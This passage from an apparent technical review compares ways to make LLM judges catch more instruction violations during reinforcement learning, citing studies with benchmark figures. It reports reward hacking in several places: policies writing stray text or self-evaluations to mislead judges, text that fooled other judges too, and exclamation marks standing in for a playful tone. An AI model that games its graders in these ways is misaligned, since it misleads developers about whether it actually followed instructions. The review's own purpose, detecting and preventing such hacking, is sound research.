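Some of the largest gains came in long conversations, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they come in one message or over several turns. They have not tested this explanation.

The results also complicate the case against fractional rewards. On AdvancedIF's complex single prompts, Llama 4 Maverick lost 10.9 points when He and colleagues trained it with a fractional reward, while Mehta and colleagues' policy gained 6 points with one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, judges and rubrics all differed, but the second shows that fractional rewards do not always lead a policy to comply only partially.

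The quality of the judge may explain part of the success. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel on 91.0% of medical criteria and 90.4% of scientific ones, rates much closer to the strong training judge's than to the weak one's. Its errors still tended to be too lenient. Mehta and colleagues looked for reward hacking by reading a sample of responses from before and after training, and saw no systematic decline. But they trained the model only once, and the judges on the outside benchmarks may share some of GPT-5-mini's leniency.

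He and colleagues gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF using a judge they had fine-tuned, and a different model graded the test. According to Mehta and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge agreed with people much better than an ordinary LLM judge, with an F1 of 0.728 compared with 0.515. However, He and colleagues used a test closer to their training data than Mehta and colleagues did, so their gain is weaker evidence of how well the skill carries over to other instructions.

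*VerIF* (Peng et al.) reports a gain on CFBench, but this gain is harder to credit to the judge alone because the reward combined the judge with rule checkers. Training with only the checkers lowered the score, so the judge's verdicts probably contributed something that the checkers could not.

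## Ways to catch more violations or limit their cost

Developers can change the training prompts, the judge or how they use its verdicts. They can also monitor training for problems and stop a run early. Researchers have directly compared violation recall for only three remedies: judging one constraint at a time, showing the judge only the relevant passage, and using code to check hard constraints. For most of the others, the evidence is the trained policy's benchmark scores, which can rise for reasons other than a better reward.

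### Simpler training prompts

Zeng and colleagues changed the training data without changing the judge. They first trained on the full dataset for about five passes and dropped every prompt that never produced a reward. Then they limited each remaining prompt to at most one soft constraint. Under this rule, the longer mug prompt would keep its word limit, its keyword and only one of its four soft constraints, such as the playful tone.

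| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.46 | 44.00 | 61.40 | 51.56 |
| Trained on the original mixture | 78.37 | 51.00 | 69.07 | 57.26 |
| Trained after the first step | 85.03 | 54.00 | 70.83 | 62.73 |
| Trained after both steps | 87.25 | 57.00 | 70.88 | 64.79 |

Of the 13.2 points gained, ordinary training on the mixture accounts for 5.7, dropping prompts for about 5.5, and limiting soft constraints for about 2.1. The 32B model scored 61.98 before training, 65.03 after training on the original mixture, and 70.55 with both changes. Its time per training step fell by 58%, from 19.63 to 8.23 minutes, because there was less to judge.

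Zeng and colleagues describe the first step as removing noise from the reward, but it can't remove the most harmful noise. The step drops prompts that never earn a reward. These provide no learning signal in GRPO anyway, so dropping them mainly makes room in each batch for prompts that do. A prompt stays in the data if the judge wrongly accepts even one response to it. Suppose no response can meet a prompt's constraints and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of attempts, with independent errors. Over five passes with eight responses each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 98.5%.

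Limiting prompts to one soft constraint targets missed violations because the judge is then in effect judging pointwise, which raised Qwen-3-32B's recall from 21% to 55% in the earlier test. Zeng and colleagues did not measure recall again on the simplified prompts. Instead, they cite the rewards during training, which followed almost the same distribution as rewards from code alone.

However, the policy gets no practice at meeting several soft constraints at once. This may be why the second step added 3 points on CFBench but only 0.05 on FollowBench, which makes its instructions harder by adding constraints one at a time. Other abilities hardly declined. The 7B model's mathematics and writing scores barely changed, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.4 points. The 32B model improved on all three.

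### Small specialised judges

In *TinyJudge*, the same team (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tried replacing the judge. They first trained a policy separately on each of seven categories of soft constraint. Training on style, structure or semantics raised its CFBench score from 44% to 49% or 50%, while training on any of the other four raised it to between 45% and 47%. The team kept only the top three categories and fine-tuned a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge each one, using pass-or-fail labels from Gemini 3 Pro. Code checked the hard constraints.

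Qwen2.5-7B averaged 61.52 on the five benchmarks with these judges, compared with 57.25 when Qwen3-32B judged the same mix of constraints. The 32B policy averaged 68.58 with these judges and 64.56 with Qwen3-32B. Judging a response took 69 milliseconds instead of 360, and training took about 8 hours instead of 23.

The paper reports "reward precision" of 85.2% for the 0.6B specialists, 91.3% for the 4B versions and 79.5% for Qwen3-32B. Gemini 3 Pro, the specialists' teacher, also supplied the correct answers for this test, so the figures measure how well the specialists copy it. The paper doesn't report violation recall. A specialist that copied its teacher perfectly would also miss every violation the teacher misses, roughly 40% of the total by IF-RewardBench's estimate.

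Reward precision also predicted the policy's results poorly. The table gives the average of the IFEval and CFBench scores for policies trained with different versions of the small judges.

| Judges | Reward precision | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 0.6B each | 85.2% | 68.41 |
| Three specialists, 4B each | 91.3% | 68.81 |
| One 4B judge for the three categories | 86.5% | 66.81 |
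| One 4B judge for all soft constraints | 75.1% | 63.85 |

Raising precision by six points improved the policy by 0.4 points. The single 4B judge agreed with Gemini slightly more often than the 0.6B specialists did, but training with it produced a worse policy. The specialists' errors might be harder to exploit, though nobody has checked. Specialists also need another round of labelling and fine-tuning for each new type of constraint.

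With an ordinary judge, the simplified prompts gave the same 7B model a higher average (64.79) than the specialists did. The runs differed in length and data, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a developer could try simplifying the prompts first because it takes fewer resources.

### Judges trained on human labels

A judge trained on human verdicts does not learn another model's leniency. He et al. collected human verdicts on rubric criteria and fine-tuned their judge on them. The judge reached an F1 of 0.728, and a policy trained with it gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF. The F1 score does not show how many more violations this judge caught than an ordinary one.

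Better labels did not remove the need for other defences. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that He and colleagues saw policies produce stray text and long evaluations of their own answers that could mislead the judge, so they added rubric criteria to penalize these tricks. This works only for tricks that someone has already noticed, and a lenient judge can also miss violations of the new criteria.

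The main drawback is that people have to produce enough verdicts to train a model, not just to test one. The labelled responses may also stop resembling what the policy writes.

### Reasoning models as judges

Reasoning improves judges' rankings on fixed test sets. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with reasoning judges also produces better policies. They treated GPT-oss-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as correct and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some of these models gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning.

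After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with GPT-oss-120B almost equally well. But policies trained with non-reasoning judges, even one with 14 billion parameters, earned rising rewards from those judges while their scores from GPT-oss-120B eventually fell. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge achieved high scores from both its judge and GPT-oss-120B.

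The policy had learned to write text that misled judges instead of doing what the user asked, and this also worked on judges it had not been trained against. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, its responses beat the baseline model's about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judge's prompt to prevent such manipulation.

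A stronger judge can remove one form of reward hacking and leave another that other strong judges also miss. Reading a sample of responses revealed the problem when the scores did not. The judges gave each response one overall score, so the experiment provides little evidence about their recall on individual constraints. The reasoning judges ran on four machines with eight graphics processors each, as much hardware as the policy's training used.

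### Code where it can decide, a judge elsewhere

The simplest combination gives each constraint to the more reliable checker. VerIF, by Peng and colleagues, uses code for hard constraints (length and keywords) and QwQ-32B for everything else. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, QwQ-32B caught 44% of hard violations in batches and the rule checker caught 81%, so using code should cut the misses on those constraints by about two thirds.

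The overall benefit is smaller because most constraints in VerIF's training data are soft. If violations are spread in the same proportions as the constraints (22.3% hard and 77.7% soft), QwQ-32B alone would catch about 36% of all violations, and adding code checks would raise that to about 44%. This gain is modest, but the code adds almost no computing time. The developer has to write and test the checkers, and must still make sure that the reward covers the task itself, through content constraints or an addition such as CALIF.

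### Critics that search for a failure

A response meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. An all-or-nothing reward, which multiplies the verdicts, is the same as taking the lowest of them:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} v_k = \min_k v_k$$

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid checking every criterion. A second model, the critic, reads the response and names one criterion it probably fails. An external validator, such as a fact-checking system or a program that runs a test, then checks only that criterion. If the response fails, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does. Both models keep training, so the critic can adapt as the policy changes.

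The critic's method raised the share of correct facts in short biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949 checks. On programming benchmarks, the critic's method averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than training on a fixed set of tests, while using about 9% as many problems.

Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic. In the programming task, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In the biography task, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than the trained one (82.5% against 81.7% with Qwen3-4B), but the policy achieved this by writing less, and its biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training.

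The critic depends entirely on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the trained model ended with a slightly smaller share of correct facts than the untrained model.

Nobody has tested this method on soft constraints, where the validator would have to be another LLM judge. Suppose a mug description breaks a rule against mentioning rival products. If the critic names the right constraint 90% of the time and the validator catches 55% of such violations, the pair catches about 50%. That is slightly less than the 55% the validator would catch by checking every constraint itself, though the pair would use less compute. Training also doesn't reward the critic for naming violations that the validator misses, so the critic would gradually stop naming them. Recall could improve if the critic also quoted the offending sentence, since judges catch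 more violations when they see only the relevant text.

### Correcting the reward

If developers know a judge's error rates, they can in principle undo their average effect. The earlier formula gives the expected reward as $f + (t-f)\,r$, where $r$ is the correct reward, $t$ the pass rate for compliant responses and $f$ the pass rate for violations. Let $y$ be the reward the judge actually gives. Solving for $r$ suggests this correction:

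$$\hat{r} = \frac{y - f}{t - f}$$

With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.45$, the corrected reward is 1.1 for a pass and −0.9 for a fail. The average reward is then correct for both compliant responses (0.95 × 1.1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 1) and violations (0.45 × 1.1 − 0.55 × 0.9 = 0). However, the correction doesn't detect any violations that the judge missed, and each of them still receives 1.1.

GRPO cancels even the average benefit if $t$ and $f$ are the same for the whole group. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift by $f$, and the division by $t-f$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

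$$\frac{\hat{r}_i - \text{mean}(\hat{r})}{\text{std}(\hat{r})} = \frac{\left(y_i - \text{mean}(y)\right)/(t-f)}{\text{std}(y)/(t-f)} = \frac{y_i - \text{mean}(y)}{\text{std}(y)}$$

The corrected rewards produce exactly the same advantages as the uncorrected ones, provided that Youden's J ($t - f$) is positive.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, let the error rates vary between prompts but keep them fixed within each group. To stop the correction from cancelling, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have, not by that of the rewards they observe. This makes every advantage in the group larger by the same factor:

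$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{observed}}}{(t-f)\,\sigma_{\text{error-free}}}$$

For the judge above, the factor is about 1.8 when half of the responses comply and 3.3 when a tenth do. The correction strengthens the learning signal, especially on hard prompts, but it does not change which responses in a group the policy learns to favor or avoid.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when GRPO training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, judge errors lower the level of compliance at which the policy settles. Their method corrects the reward using error rates estimated from data, which strengthens the training signal relative to the penalty. It gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming over the same reward models without correction, but they did not test it on instruction following. A developer could probably get part of the same effect by weakening the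 penalty, without measuring error rates.

The correction does more when error rates differ within a group. This can happen with a fractional reward, if the developer corrects each constraint's verdict before averaging. Suppose code checks the mug's word limit perfectly and the judge above checks the tone:

| Response | Correct reward | Expected reward, uncorrected | Expected reward, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
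| Within the limit but dry | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Playful but too long | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Without the correction, the policy gets more reward by breaking the tone constraint, which the LLM judges, than by breaking the constraint that code checks. The correction removes that incentive by doubling the weight of the tone verdict, but this also doubles the random variation that the verdict adds to the reward.

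Corrected verdicts work less well with an all-or-nothing reward, which multiplies the verdicts together. With five judged constraints, a response that fails two would receive a reward of $1.1^3 \times (-0.9)^2$, or about 1.08, because the two negative numbers have a positive product. The average over many responses is still correct if the errors are independent, but individual rewards like this make learning very noisy.

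Error rates can also depend on the response, as with the judge that mistakes exclamation marks for playfulness. Correcting every response with the same pair of average error rates leaves this bias in place. A developer who knew about the bias could correct responses with and without exclamation marks separately. Every version of the correction also needs fresh human labels as the policy changes.

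### Watching for trouble during training

An audit compares the judge's verdicts with more reliable ones at intervals during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three stronger models, which requires three extra judgements per criterion at every checkpoint. People can do a smaller audit by labelling a random sample of the responses the judge passed. If 10 of 100 sampled passes are wrong early in training and 25 of 100 are wrong later, the 95% Wilson intervals for the share of wrong passes are 6% to 17% and 18% to 34%, so samples of this size can reveal a clear deterioration. To estimate violation recall, people must also label some of the responses the judge rejected.

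The same paper offers a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\,\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more likely when the rubric is visible. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. For example, seeing "the tone is playful" in a rubric should hardly change what a policy writes if it has learned to describe mugs playfully, but should still change it if the policy has only learned to add exclamation marks that the judge wrongly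 scores as playful.

The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. With a weak judge, a developer who followed only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

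Stopping training at the right time limits the damage but does not replace a better judge. The medical policy trained with the weak judge scored 0.293 on HealthBench at its best, lower than the 0.316 the strong judge's policy scored at its last checkpoint. The gap also measures only progress on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric. The evidence comes from one training run per setting, and nobody has tested the gap on prompts with ordinary instruction-following constraints.

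### The price of higher recall

Any judge can reach 100% recall by failing every response, so a remedy is useful only if it catches violations without rejecting too many compliant responses. Remedies differ widely in this respect. When shown only the relevant passage, Gemma-4-31B wrongly rejected very few additional responses, whereas Qwen2.5-32B added more wrong rejections than correct detections.

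Choosing a more capable judge can reduce both errors. These figures from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* are shares of all medical criteria, with the panel's majority vote as the reference:

| Judge | Wrongly passed | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Switching the judge from Qwen3-30B-A3B to GPT-4o-mini reduces missed violations but increases wrong rejections, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B reduces both kinds of error but takes more computing time.

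A developer who can't afford a better judge can make the grading stricter, for example by passing a constraint only if several judges all pass it. The table shows the effect when each judge passes 95% of met constraints and 45% of broken ones, and the judges' errors are independent. Each prompt has five constraints and an all-or-nothing reward. The last column gives the average difference in GRPO advantage between compliant responses and those with one violation, when each kind makes up half of the responses.

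| Judges that must all pass | Recall per constraint | Compliant responses rewarded | Responses with one violation rewarded | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 77% | 37% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 13% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 5% | 0.95 |

Adding a second judge strengthens the learning signal. With a third, the judges catch even more violations, but they withhold the reward from more than half of the compliant responses, and the signal gets no stronger. With more constraints per prompt, wrong rejections accumulate faster and the best number of judges falls.

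Real judges would gain less than this because their errors are not independent. Running Qwen-3-32B seven times and taking a majority vote barely improved its rankings, and judges from different families may still accept the same partly met criteria. A stricter rule can't catch violations that every judge misses, but it still adds wrong rejections.

How strict a judge should be depends on the kind of missed violations that strictness would remove. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic wrong rejections mostly slowed learning, while systematic missed violations could stop or reverse it. Rejecting some good responses is therefore reasonable if it closes a loophole that the policy could exploit. It is a poor way to remove scattered errors when few responses comply, because the policy then loses rewards that it already rarely earns.
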